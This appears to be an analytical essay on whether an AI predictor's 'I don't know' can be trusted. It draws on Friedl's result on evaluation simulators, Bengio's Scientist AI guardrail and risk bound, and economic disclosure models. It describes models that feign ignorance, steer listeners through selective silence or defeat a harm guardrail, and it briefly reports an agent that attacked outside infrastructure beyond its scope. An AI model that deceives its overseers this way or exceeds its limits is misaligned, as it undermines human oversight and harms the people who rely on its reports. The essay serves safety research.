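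Such a rule is easier to write than to train for. A trainer can check the claim "The train is late" by looking at the train, but can check "I don't know" only by examining the model.

### Honest answers and approved answers

Friedl and colleagues study a simpler form of this problem, in which the agent always has to answer. They define the honest answer as the agent's best guess. The possible answers are the values of some variable, such as "sunny" and "not sunny", and don't include "I don't know".

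The theorem's example is an AI that receives weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine, so the AI's developers can't check an answer about sunshine directly. An evaluator, either a person or an automatic process, forms its own best guess and rewards the AI for matching it. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess instead of its own is an evaluation simulator. The human simulator in the SmartVault example is one kind.

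The theorem has four main premises. Rewards depend only on the agent's answers and on things the developers can observe. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training conditions but would make some elsewhere. The agent is capable enough to earn the highest expected reward in every training condition. Finally, for all the developers know, the training strategy could produce any agent that does this.

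The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of giving the answer the evaluator will approve. While the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same answers achieve both goals, so an agent that pursues either one does perfectly in training. Once the evaluator makes a mistake, the goals require different answers. Training could have produced an agent with either goal, because the rewards did not distinguish between them. Therefore, no such training strategy can guarantee an honest agent.

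The theorem's conclusion concerns certainty, and it gives no probability that training will produce an evaluation simulator. It also doesn't apply to developers who have good reason to think that their training favours honest agents. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Their harsher result, that an evaluator with learnable mistakes makes every sufficiently capable agent dishonest, also requires that the agent's answer affect nothing except its reward. That assumption is reasonable for a report on yesterday's sunshine, but less so for a prediction of a bank run, which could help cause one.

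In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) borrow from Confucius to define an honest model as one that answers the questions it knows and admits that it doesn't know the rest. To test whether a model knows the answer to a question, they sample several answers and calculate the fraction that are correct, which they call the expected accuracy. The model counts as knowing the answer only if this fraction reaches a chosen threshold. For example, three correct answers out of ten give an expected accuracy of 0.3.

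This makes the definition usable, but accuracy is a poor measure of knowledge when a model might be withholding something. A model that hid a fact in all ten samples would count as ignorant of it, and its "I don't know" would count as honest. Yang and colleagues partly address this by recording questions that each model answered correctly before their training but declines after it. That can reveal withholding that began during the training, but not withholding that was already there. They also identify admissions of ignorance by phrases such as "I'm not able to", which a model might also use to refuse.

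### Adding "I don't know" to the allowed answers

Friedl and colleagues do not analyse what happens when an agent may abstain, so the rest of this argument is an inference from their definitions.

In another of their examples, an agent judges whether computer programs are correct, and a human engineer marks its judgements. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for a judgement that the engineer approves, 0 for one that the engineer rejects, and 0.8 for "I don't know". To earn the most points, it should abstain whenever its best answer has less than an 80% chance of approval. If the engineer is always right, the chance of approval equals the chance of being correct. The agent therefore abstains exactly when it is less than 80% sure, so we can tell without looking inside it that its "I don't know" is true by that threshold.

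An evaluation simulator would behave identically to the honest agent in training. Suppose both agents then see a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find reliably, and each is 99% sure the bug is there. The honest agent answers "incorrect". If the simulator estimates a 95% chance that the engineer would pass the program, it answers "correct", which is the confident falsehood from the original theorem. If it estimates a 60% chance, neither answer is likely enough to win approval, so it falsely answers "I don't know" despite being 99% sure that the program has a bug.

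The same argument seems to apply when abstention is allowed. The two agents still earn the same rewards in training and still behave differently when the engineer makes mistakes. Allowing "I don't know" turns some of the simulator's false verdicts into feigned ignorance, which may be less dangerous, but it doesn't make the simulator honest.

Abstention also creates a problem that the original setting lacks. Friedl and colleagues note that an evaluator's random mistakes may leave the incentive for honesty intact. If the engineer marks a random quarter of the programs wrongly, an agent that has to answer still does best by giving the verdict it considers most probable. But if abstaining earns 0.8 points, even a completely certain agent expects only 0.75 points for answering. It earns more by saying "I don't know" to every question, and nearly all of those statements could be false.

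The developers could correct for this by lowering the reward for abstaining. An agent that is 80% sure has a 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65 chance of approval, so a reward of 0.65 restores the intended threshold. But to find that number, they have to know how often the engineer is wrong, and a single reward works only if the error rate is about the same for every kind of program. If the engineer makes more mistakes on difficult programs, it will encourage the agent to feign ignorance about those programs.

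Some agents would earn full marks in training but abstain on every question unlike the training questions. An indifferent training strategy could just as well produce such an agent as an honest agent or an evaluation simulator. Bengio's partial answer to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge amounts to a bet that training yields either the honest agent or the abstaining one. The theorem doesn't refute this, but it means that something other than rewards for correct answers must justify the bet, such as how networks generalise. Even if the bet succeeds, the abstaining agent's "I don't know" would be false whenever it had already worked out the answer.

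## The argument that silence is safe

Bengio's case for tolerating withheld knowledge depends on how people act on the system's answers. In the FAR.AI talk, Bengio proposed allowing an action only if the system's stated probability of harm is below a threshold. If the system isn't sure, people should "be conservative and not do the action". On this view, withheld knowledge makes the system less useful but no less safe.

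The argument needs four premises:

- A confident "this is not harmful" is reliable.
- Every "unknown" leads to the default action, which usually means not doing what somebody proposed.
- The default action is harmless.
- Nothing selects the questions that end in "unknown" in order to bring about some outcome.

Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete some old files. If the system confidently classifies the deletion as harmless, the agent deletes them and no harm follows. If the system outputs "unknown", the files stay, which is also harmless. The premise about selection is needed because a pattern of silences could influence what people believe, even if each silence is harmless by itself.

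The reliability of confident answers depends on epistemic caution, which offers no protection when the posterior is wrong. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for their paper, describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions. It says the case doesn't by itself cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

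### Estimating first, releasing afterwards

The predictor always returns a number between 0 and 1, never "noprediction". Separate software, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, decides whether to release the number. This decision depends on consequences, and they want such decisions to follow explicit criteria that people can audit rather than hidden preferences inside the network. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guardrail, which makes this check, is already "a kind of agentic thing" because it chooses with the aim of avoiding dangerous actions. He also said society should decide how much risk to accept for each kind of harm.

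For each question, the software first obtains the predictor's answer. It then asks the predictor for two more probabilities: how likely a harm named by the designers is if the system releases the answer, and how likely the same harm is if the system outputs "noprediction". It converts both into log-odds and subtracts:

rise = logit(harm if released) − logit(harm if withheld), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

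A negative result counts as zero. If the rise reaches a set limit, the software withholds the answer.

Suppose the harm has a probability of 1% under silence and 2% under release. The log-odds go from ln(0.01 / 0.99) = −4.60 to ln(0.02 / 0.98) = −3.89, a rise of about 0.70. This exceeds a limit of 0.5, so the software outputs "noprediction".

The rule is strict about rare harms because it uses log-odds. A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% is also a change of about 0.69 in log-odds, so the software would withhold that answer too. The rule is more lenient when harm is already likely. With a limit of 0.5, a release may raise the probability of harm from 1% to about 1.6%, or from 50% to about 62%, which is almost twenty times as large an increase in absolute terms.

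Both estimates are answers to "what if" questions about the system's own output. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

Small rises can also accumulate. If ten releases each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4, each stays within a limit of 0.5. But if the rises add up, together they take the probability of harm from 1% to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole deployment, and acknowledge that checking each release separately does not guarantee that the system stays within it. They suggest dividing the total limit among the releases. If the limit for all ten were 0.5, each could raise the log-odds by only 0.05, and the system would withhold far more answers.

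### When the predictor is unsure about harm

The rule in the talk and the rule in the paper treat uncertainty differently. In the talk, an action goes ahead only if the probability of harm is below a threshold, so an estimate of 0.5 stops it. The paper's rule looks at the rise from one estimate to another, so if the predictor returns 0.5 for both, the rise is zero and the software releases the answer.

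The table compares the paper's rule, which has a limit of 0.5, with a rule that withholds whenever the estimated harm under release is above 5%.

| Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Paper's rule | Fixed 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Withhold | Release |
| 29% | 30% | 0.05 | Release | Withhold |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | Release | Withhold |

The last row is a problem for the premise that every "unknown" leads to the default action, because both estimates of harm would be "unknown" and the result is a release.

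This hardly matters for the constant predictor, because the software would only ever release the number 0.5. But it matters a lot for a selective predictor that returns 0.5 on every question about harm and the posterior on everything else. In LawZero's toxin example, such a predictor would still give 55% as the chance that the user's steps work. Its estimate of harm would be 0.5 whether the software released this figure or withheld it, so the user would get the figure. This predictor's failure set is empty, so a predictor can have epistemic caution and still disable the guardrail.

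The cautious choice of starting training with logits near zero has the same problem. It helps if the software compares an estimate of harm with a fixed limit. But under the difference rule, two estimates near 0.5 usually produce a rise near zero, so the software releases the answer.

Bengio and colleagues offer some protection. They require training to give weight to questions about harm, recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large, and suggest that future systems estimate the predictor's error and adjust the limit accordingly. They also expect ambiguity to make the guardrail more conservative. Suppose a description of a harm has two equally plausible readings. On the first, the probability of harm is 1% whether or not the system releases the answer. On the second, releasing the answer raises the probability from 1% to 3%. The average then rises from 1% to 2%, which is enough to withhold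 the answer. But this works only if the predictor's estimates reflect that releasing the answer makes harm more likely on the second reading.

A simple repair would be to release an answer only if the predictor confidently affirms a statement such as "releasing this answer raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.5". An "unknown" about that statement would then lead to "noprediction", so uncertainty about harm would again trigger the default action. This is closer to the rule Bengio described in the talk. Coverage would fall, because the system would also withhold many harmless answers whose effects it could not estimate well enough.

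### Silences that trigger nothing, and silences that people override

Even a repaired guardrail acts only when there is a proposed action to release or refuse. The owner of the plant with the failing valve might only ask whether the valve will fail this year. The posterior probability of failure is 0.98, but the selective predictor returns 0.5, which the owner reads as "unknown". Because nobody has proposed an action, the guardrail does not intervene, and the plant keeps running.

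The owner could decide in advance to shut the plant down unless the system confidently predicts that the valve will hold. But shutting down is also an action, and if the plant heats a hospital, the system may be unable to clear either choice as harmless. The owner then can't follow the rule "do nothing that the system hasn't cleared".

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a wider set of responses. The software around the predictor can let an action proceed, ask for further verification or human approval, or withhold the action and trigger a safer fallback. The plant, for example, might run at reduced pressure while an engineer inspects the valve. Such a fallback is better than inaction, but somebody has to design one for each kind of decision, and its safety depends on that design as well as on the predictor's honesty.

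Frequent abstention also gives people a reason to override the default. Suppose a system refuses to clear 100 actions a day, one of them harmful, and a supervisor reviews each by hand. After finding that 99 of the 100 refusals were unnecessary, the supervisor may start approving the actions without reading them, including the harmful one. If the system could confidently have cleared 90 of the harmless actions but reported them as unknown, those reports contribute to the problem, because with only ten cases a day the supervisor would have had more time and more reason to check each one. The size of this effect would depend on the workplace, but a safety argument that relies on people obeying every "unknown" has to allow for it.

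AI agents may not follow a default of inaction either. Lu and Bengio quote an agent's written reasoning before an attack on the company Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The agent wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its intended scope, but that the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing it. It concluded, "We should continue." No Scientist AI guardrail was involved, but the case is a good reason to enforce the default in software that the agent cannot change, since telling an agent to stop may not be enough.

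### When doing nothing causes the harm

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes withholding is the conservative option. They say the right threshold "requires separate analysis" where abstention carries risk.

A pharmacy might check prescriptions with a predictor and print a warning only when the predictor is confident that two drugs are dangerous together. For one patient, the posterior probability of a dangerous interaction is 0.97, above the pharmacy's threshold of 0.95, but the predictor returns 0.5. The pharmacy prints no warning, the pharmacist hands over both drugs, and the patient bleeds internally. The system has made no false statement about the drugs, and the pharmacist has followed the planned default of dispensing when there is no warning.

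The guardrail could cause the same injury even if the predictor returned 0.97. Suppose the designers named only deliberate poisoning as the harm to avoid. Because the warning contains facts about the drugs, releasing it raises the probability of poisoning from 0.001% to 0.002%. This raises the natural log of the probability by about 0.69, so the guardrail withholds the warning. Yet the warning would have cut this patient's risk of bleeding from 30% to 1%.

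A broader definition of harm would fix the second case. If it included accidental bleeding, releasing the warning would lower the total probability of harm, the rise would count as zero, and the pharmacist would see the warning. But no definition of harm can recover the answer in the first case, where the predictor itself returned 0.5.

The formal measure of danger doesn't detect either injury if total silence would have been at least as bad. Bengio and colleagues measure a predictor's danger by how much its guarded deployment raises the log-odds of the named harm above a policy of always outputting "noprediction". A system that always abstains therefore has zero excess risk by definition. Negative differences also count as zero, so a system that lowers the risk of bleeding from 30% to 25% by releasing a few warnings and withholding the rest gets the same score as one that lowers it to 1%.

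Measuring excess risk against an installed but silent system avoids blaming the system for harms that would have happened whatever it released. But installing a silent system may be worse than having no system. For example, if a pharmacist's manual checks of every prescription kept the risk at 3%, and replacing them with a silent machine raises it to 30%, the machine's excess risk under the formal measure is still zero.

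In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio discussed a predictor that always answers "I don't know". He said it would really be giving a probability far from 0 and 1, which is better on serious safety questions than the excessive confidence of current models. This is a good defence when the predictor lacks the answer, because a pharmacist who knows that this happens often may look the drugs up elsewhere. The defence is weaker when the predictor has the answer but withholds it, because the patient could have been warned.

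One reply is to assess silence as an action. Lu and Bengio give the example of an AI agent that proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Withholding the patch leaves the old vulnerability open, and the predictor can estimate that risk too. Software that uses these estimates could then choose the less harmful option instead of assuming that inaction is safe. But the comparison needs informative answers about both options. If the predictor withholds what it knows about either one, the software may choose badly, so anyone who makes this reply can no longer claim that withholding knowledge only makes the predictor less useful.

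### Why the silences should serve no purpose

The software withholds answers to prevent harm, so every "noprediction" serves an explicit purpose. The premise that nothing selects the unanswered questions therefore applies only to cases where the predictor returns a number near 0.5 even though it could give a more accurate one.

Bengio and colleagues defend this premise with consequence-invariance, the requirement that training not reward or select a predictor because of what its answers would bring about. LawZero illustrates the risk with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game to be right. A network rewarded for predictions that came true after their release could similarly learn to influence events. Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of data. It could still learn to predict the consequences of an answer, but training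 would score only how well those predictions matched the posterior. Lu and Bengio say that this removes any incentive to conceal information to bring about a preferred outcome.

Bengio and colleagues use a counter on a number line to show what the formal condition about swapping futures rules out. The counter moves one step left or right at a time, and the released predictions influence the direction. Left and right are mirror images, so if the answers of a predictor that meets the condition push the counter towards +5 at one position, they must push it equally towards −5 at the mirror-image position. Such a predictor cannot steer the counter to +5 from every starting point, but it could steer it to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

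Consequence-invariance therefore doesn't exclude every possible target. Bengio and colleagues also require only that training treat a predictor and its swapped version the same way, not that every predictor meet the condition, since an imperfect one can break the symmetry through ordinary errors. They still call the requirement on training strong and difficult to test or certify from behaviour alone.

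A network might also acquire goals that nobody rewarded. One argument in a discussion of the LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* is that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses by expected effects, because consequentialists are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A commenter objected that developers normally make predictors by fitting them to past observations and then extrapolating, so there is no need to imagine an agent trapped in a box. The commenter is right about the method, but that doesn't settle which kind of model fits best.

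Bengio and colleagues argue that a harmful plan would need many errors in the right places, whether a predictor's errors come from a hidden goal or from poor approximation. They also argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a pattern.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Their main safety result, Theorem 5.26, turns this argument into an inequality. A predictor is dangerous if the posterior says that deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the named harm above total silence by more than the limit for the whole deployment. At every stage of training,

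probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by sorting predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss. R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. C<sub>bad</sub> is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If R<sub>shell</sub> were one in a billion and C<sub>bad</sub> were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

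The proof starts within each band, where the share of dangerous predictors before training is at most R<sub>shell</sub>. The share during training is at most C<sub>bad</sub> times the share before training. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>. The theorem assumes that a finite C<sub>bad</sub> exists. The bound is reassuring only if both factors are small enough, and Bengio and colleagues argue informally that they are.

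Consequence-invariance is the reason given for expecting C<sub>bad</sub> to be small. Without a signal that rewards harmful effects, training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for instance if they shared a feature that the training algorithm responds to.

Bengio and colleagues expect R<sub>shell</sub> to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 healthy users. The guardrail would have to misjudge about 100 critical messages for each user, or about 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They say that the numbers are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

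But that number is tiny almost entirely because of the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose 1% of predictors had never learned how slow emotional pressure harms people, and this one gap caused all 10,000 errors. Then 1% of predictors would be dangerous. Similarly, a predictor that returns 0.5 on every question about harm has a single shortcoming that keeps the guardrail from detecting added risk anywhere. This shortcoming requires no goal or plan, and it might be fairly common if questions about harm are harder to learn than others.

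Giving harm questions more weight in training would raise the loss of such a predictor and move it to another band, but that wouldn't necessarily lower R<sub>shell</sub>, which depends on the worst band. Bengio and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in an appendix, where they note that their estimate of rarity weakens if the errors that cause harm line up with ways the network can vary widely with little change in its loss.

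Neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors, especially the bands where training tends to end. Finding many would refute the claim that R<sub>shell</sub> is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

The theorem also gives no reason to expect informative answers. If training always produced the constant predictor, and people treated its 0.5 as no answer, the excess risk would be zero and the bound would hold. The bound would not protect the pharmacy's patient, because it covers only harm beyond what total silence would cause.

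For readers who doubt that C<sub>bad</sub> is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result. With enough training, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the deployment becomes as safe as one whose guardrail uses the posterior. The result also assumes that a deployment using the posterior stays within the overall risk limit. But a predictor that matches the posterior gives every confident answer the posterior supports. The simpler result therefore applies only once the predictor has stopped withholding such answers, when the argument that silence is safe is no longer needed.

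## How selective silence can steer a listener

The argument that silence is safe assumes that the unanswered questions aren't chosen to bring about some outcome. Economists have studied what happens when this assumption fails. In their disclosure models, a speaker who wants to influence a listener can report a fact or withhold it, but can't misreport it. A system whose confident answers are reliable is under much the same constraint.

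One example is a dealer who sells used valves. A laboratory test measures the fraction of a valve's working life that remains. The result is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the laboratory issues a certificate that nobody can forge. The dealer can show the buyer the certificate or say "I don't know". The buyer pays in proportion to the remaining life she expects, so the dealer wants her estimate to be high.

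### When silence gives everything away

Suppose the buyer knows that the dealer has tested every valve. If the dealer showed only results above 0.8, the remaining valves would average 0.4, so a valve at 0.6 would sell for more with its certificate than without. But once the dealer shows every result above 0.4, the average for the remaining valves falls to 0.2, and a valve at 0.3 would also sell for more with its certificate. The average keeps halving, a process economists call unravelling, until the dealer has a reason to show every certificate except that of a worthless valve.

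Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the result with a seller of apples whose boxes hold up to 100. If the seller says a box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Grossman concluded that when disclosure is free and buyers can check it at no cost after the sale, the law only needs to ban lying and doesn't need to force sellers to disclose what they know, even if there is only one seller and the buyers have never dealt with him before.

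In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion with a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data. The buyer adopts "a strategy of extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman leaves out is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom pointed out that this works only if the buyer can verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying a salesman whose amount of data is random and can't be verified, but left that case to others.

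A guarantee about confident answers corresponds to Grossman's ban on lying. Grossman's argument also assumes that listeners know the speaker has the answer. The guarantee doesn't ensure this, because an "unknown" may instead come from too little evidence or computing power.

Unravelling can also stop short when listeners know that the speaker is informed. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a lecture on communication between managers and investors, includes a model in which disclosure has a cost, such as revealing something useful to competitors. If showing a certificate costs the dealer 0.1 in the same units as the price, the dealer hides every result below 0.2. A valve without a certificate then sells for 0.1, while a valve with a result of 0.15 would earn only 0.05 if the dealer paid to show its certificate.

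### When bad news hides among real ignorance

A predictor that answers "unknown" is closer to the case that Milgrom left open. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In the resulting model, the manager has no information with some probability, and can't prove having none. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model further. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager is ignorant or hiding bad news, so managers disclose only part of what they know.

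In the valve example, suppose the dealer has tested a valve with probability p and otherwise knows nothing about it. The dealer truthfully says "I don't know" about untested valves, but can say the same about a valve whose certificate shows a bad result. The dealer's best strategy is to show results above a cut-off T and claim ignorance about those below it.

To find T, start with what "I don't know" should tell the buyer. Untested valves are a share 1 − p of the total, and their average is 1/2. Tested valves with results below T are a share pT, and their average is T/2. The average for all valves that the dealer claims not to know about is therefore

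m = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pT × T/2] / [(1 − p) + pT]

A buyer who understands the dealer's policy will pay m for such a valve. At the cut-off, showing the certificate and hiding it must bring the same price, or the dealer would gain by moving the cut-off. So T = m, which rearranges to

(1 − p)(1 − 2T) = pT²

Adding (1 − p)T² to both sides gives

(1 − p)(1 − T)² = T²

Writing s for √(1 − p) and taking square roots gives s(1 − T) = T, so

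T = s / (1 + s)

The cut-off is 1/3 if the dealer tests 75% of valves (s = 0.5) and 1/11 if the dealer tests 99% (s = 0.1). As p approaches 1, the cut-off approaches 0, which leads to unravelling again.

Substituting T into (1 − p) + pT gives s, so the dealer says "I don't know" about a share s of the valves. Untested valves make up a share s² of the total, so s is also the fraction of these statements that are sincere.

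| Chance that the dealer has tested the valve | Cut-off | Share of valves with "I don't know" | Share of those statements that are feigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Better-informed dealers hide a narrower range of results, but more of their claims of ignorance are false. The dealer in the last row has 90% coverage and is never wrong about a valve. An inspector who looked only at coverage and selective risk would probably be impressed, even though nine in ten of this dealer's claims of ignorance are false.

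Jiang explains the effect as a "benefit of doubt" that investors give a silent manager because the manager may be uninformed. Managers with bad news exploit this by staying silent. The benefit shrinks as investors become more confident that the manager has information, for instance when an earnings announcement is near.

A speaker can also reveal earlier concealment. Suppose the dealer has a certificate for 0.3 and claims ignorance. The buyer then hears that the valve comes from a faulty batch and lowers her estimate to 0.15. The dealer now benefits from producing the certificate, but its date proves that the dealer already knew the result when claiming ignorance. Jung and Kwon describe the same pattern among managers. After investors learn of bad news from another source, managers may disclose that it is less bad than investors feared.

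In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors sometimes find out whether a firm has received information, and the firm hides less as this becomes more likely. This suggests that auditing withheld answers to check what the speaker knew would discourage withholding, at least by a speaker that responds to incentives.

### Correct on average, but still steered

Suppose the dealer tests 75% of valves and hides results below 1/3. A buyer who takes "I don't know" at face value expects a remaining life of 1/2, the average for all valves, but the correct estimate is 1/3. Her estimates across all valves, with and without certificates, average 0.58, while the true average is 0.5.

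A buyer who knows the dealer's policy makes no such error on average. She estimates 1/3 for the half of the valves without a certificate, and the other half average 2/3, which gives 0.5 overall. Smith makes the general point in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that a firm's expected price in this model equals its expected value, whatever its disclosure policy, so the firm can't make rational investors overvalue it on average by keeping quiet.

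This buyer is still less well informed than she could be. If the dealer showed every certificate, her average squared error would be about 0.021, all of it from untested valves. With selective silence it is 0.037, and it would be 0.051 if she also took the silence at face value. A dealer who really hasn't tested a valve is also worse off, getting 1/3 for it instead of 1/2, because the buyer can't tell whether the dealer is hiding a certificate.

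Being right on average doesn't protect her decisions either. Suppose the price is fixed, and the buyer takes any valve that she expects to have at least 0.3 of its life left. The dealer now hides results below 0.3. Valves without a certificate still average about 0.33, because so many of them are untested, so she buys every valve. The dealer knew that 22.5% of all the valves were below her standard, and she would have refused those if she had seen their results. She buys the same valves she would have bought if none had been tested, even though she understands the dealer's policy.

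To correct for selective silence, a listener also has to know what the speaker wants. Suppose the buyer's adviser has a 75% chance of knowing the test result and may secretly work for the dealer, who wants a high estimate, or for a rival, who wants a low one. If both are equally likely, the buyer can't tell from silence which way to adjust, so her estimate stays at 1/2. The dealer's adviser can then raise her estimate by hiding any result below 1/2, whereas a known ally of the dealer could do so only for results below 1/3. Her estimates average 0.59 if the adviser works for the dealer and 0.41 if he works for the rival. People who suspect that an AI system has a hidden goal, but don't know what it is, would be in the same position.

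A fixed default action removes some of these opportunities. If the plant's owner never goes ahead after an "unknown", a system cannot get a dangerous plan approved by claiming ignorance about it. But the same rule lets the system block any plan by answering "unknown". Suppose the system has worked out that three contractors' proposed repairs are all equally safe. If it confidently clears one and answers "unknown" about the others, the owner hires the contractor the system selected. The clearance is true and the repair does no harm, so the argument that silence is safe holds for this repair. Yet the system has decided who gets the work, and it could do so again with every later contract.

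### How people read silence

Unravelling depends on listeners assuming the worst when a speaker stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this in a laboratory game played for cash. A sender privately saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high.

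The receivers knew that the sender had seen the number, so the theory predicts they would read silence as a 1. If senders hid 1s and 2s equally often, the best estimate after silence would be 1.5. A receiver who treated silence as meaningless would guess 3, the middle of the range.

Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so the information did not fully unravel. Many receivers trusted silence too much. Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they believed. Receivers' guesses were closely related to their stated beliefs about the hidden numbers, so they were not simply guessing carelessly. How much senders withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do. These expectations were accurate on average, so senders had apparently noticed that receivers trusted silence too much.

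The excess trust appeared when receivers did not get repeated feedback. In Grossman's argument, buyers need no experience with a seller because they can infer what silence means from the seller's motives. The experiment suggests that many people make this inference only after seeing the hidden number several times. Users of an AI system may rarely get such feedback. Someone who hears "unknown" may never learn the answer, let alone whether the system had it.

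Wishful thinking can also make people less sceptical. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet ran disclosure games in which the hidden fact was either neutral or relevant to the receiver's self-image. Receivers were less sceptical when scepticism would lead them to an unwelcome conclusion about themselves. A patient who hopes to be healthy might similarly be too ready to take "unknown" as reassuring.

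*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment that extends the game to senders who choose which of several attributes to disclose. The idea is that seeing which attributes the sender revealed and which the sender hid may help a receiver think about why. The valve buyer can easily excuse one missing certificate, but a row of twenty valves in which every certificate on display is above 1/3 would look suspicious.

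Outside the laboratory, speakers are sometimes more open than the models predict. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and cites an analysis that found that models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often managers forecast it. The models assume that managers care only about the current share price, but real managers may also want a reputation for candour, or fear that shareholders will sue them for withholding bad news. Both motives depend on somebody eventually finding out what the manager knew.

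### Speakers without a preference

All of these models assume a speaker who prefers some beliefs or actions over others. A disinterested predictor is meant to lack such preferences. If consequence-invariant training works as Bengio and colleagues hope, the predictor won't choose a cut-off like the dealer's. The disclosure models therefore show how a system with such preferences could steer a listener while keeping a promise that covers only its confident answers, but they don't show that Scientist AI would do so.

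The people who run a disinterested predictor may still have preferences. A company that sells both valves and access to a predictor could set the software to output "unknown" in place of answers about its own valves. The predictor would still be disinterested, but the customer would face Dye's problem with the company as the speaker. A separate symbol such as "noprediction" would help only if the company used it honestly.

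Taking "unknown" at face value can be a mistake even when nobody chose which questions to leave unanswered. Suppose 5% of valves are defective, and a predictor that is worse at recognising defects than sound metal answers "unknown" for 60% of defective valves and 10% of sound ones. Defective valves labelled "unknown" are then 3% of all valves and sound ones 9.5%, so a valve with that label has a 24% chance of being defective, almost five times the overall rate.

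This bias is easier to correct than the dealer's. An engineer could inspect a sample of the valves the predictor labelled "unknown", find that about a quarter are defective, and treat the rest accordingly. The correction would stay valid as long as the valves and the predictor didn't change. A dealer who learned of such a correction would adjust the cut-off in response, but a predictor whose answers don't depend on the listener's reaction would not.

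## Limits on how often a predictor may abstain

An inspector who can't tell which abstentions are honest could still limit how many there are. If a system may answer "I don't know" only a certain number of times, or is penalized each time, it has less room to hide what it knows among honest admissions of ignorance. Researchers in selective prediction also penalize abstention, although their main concern is error, not deception. They want systems that decline doubtful cases without declining too many.

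### The price of an abstention

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a selective predictor as a pair of functions. For each question x, f(x) is the forced answer, the best guess the system would give if it couldn't abstain. The function g(x) is 1 if the system releases that answer and 0 if it abstains. Then

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

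Here the loss is 1 if f(x) is wrong and 0 if it is right, and E is the average over the questions the system receives.

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the best choice of g for a system that knows the posterior. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention. If a statement has probability p of being true, the expected penalty is 1 − p for answering "true" and p for answering "false". The system should answer "true" if p is above 1 − c, answer "false" if p is below c, and abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2. The system should then answer "true" at any probability above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

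A confidence classifier with thresholds at 0.95 and 0.05 follows Chow's rule for c = 0.05, which suits somebody who would accept 20 abstentions to avoid one error. If an abstention is at least half as bad as an error, the system should always guess, because its best guess on a true-or-false question is wrong at most half the time.

Changing c moves the system along a risk–coverage curve, which shows the lowest selective risk it can reach at each level of coverage. Suppose a system's confidence in its best guess is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, and is always accurate. Chow's rule then gives these results:

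| Cost of an abstention | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 25% | 250 |
| 0.20 | 40% | 10% | 40 |
| 0.10 | 20% | 5% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5 |

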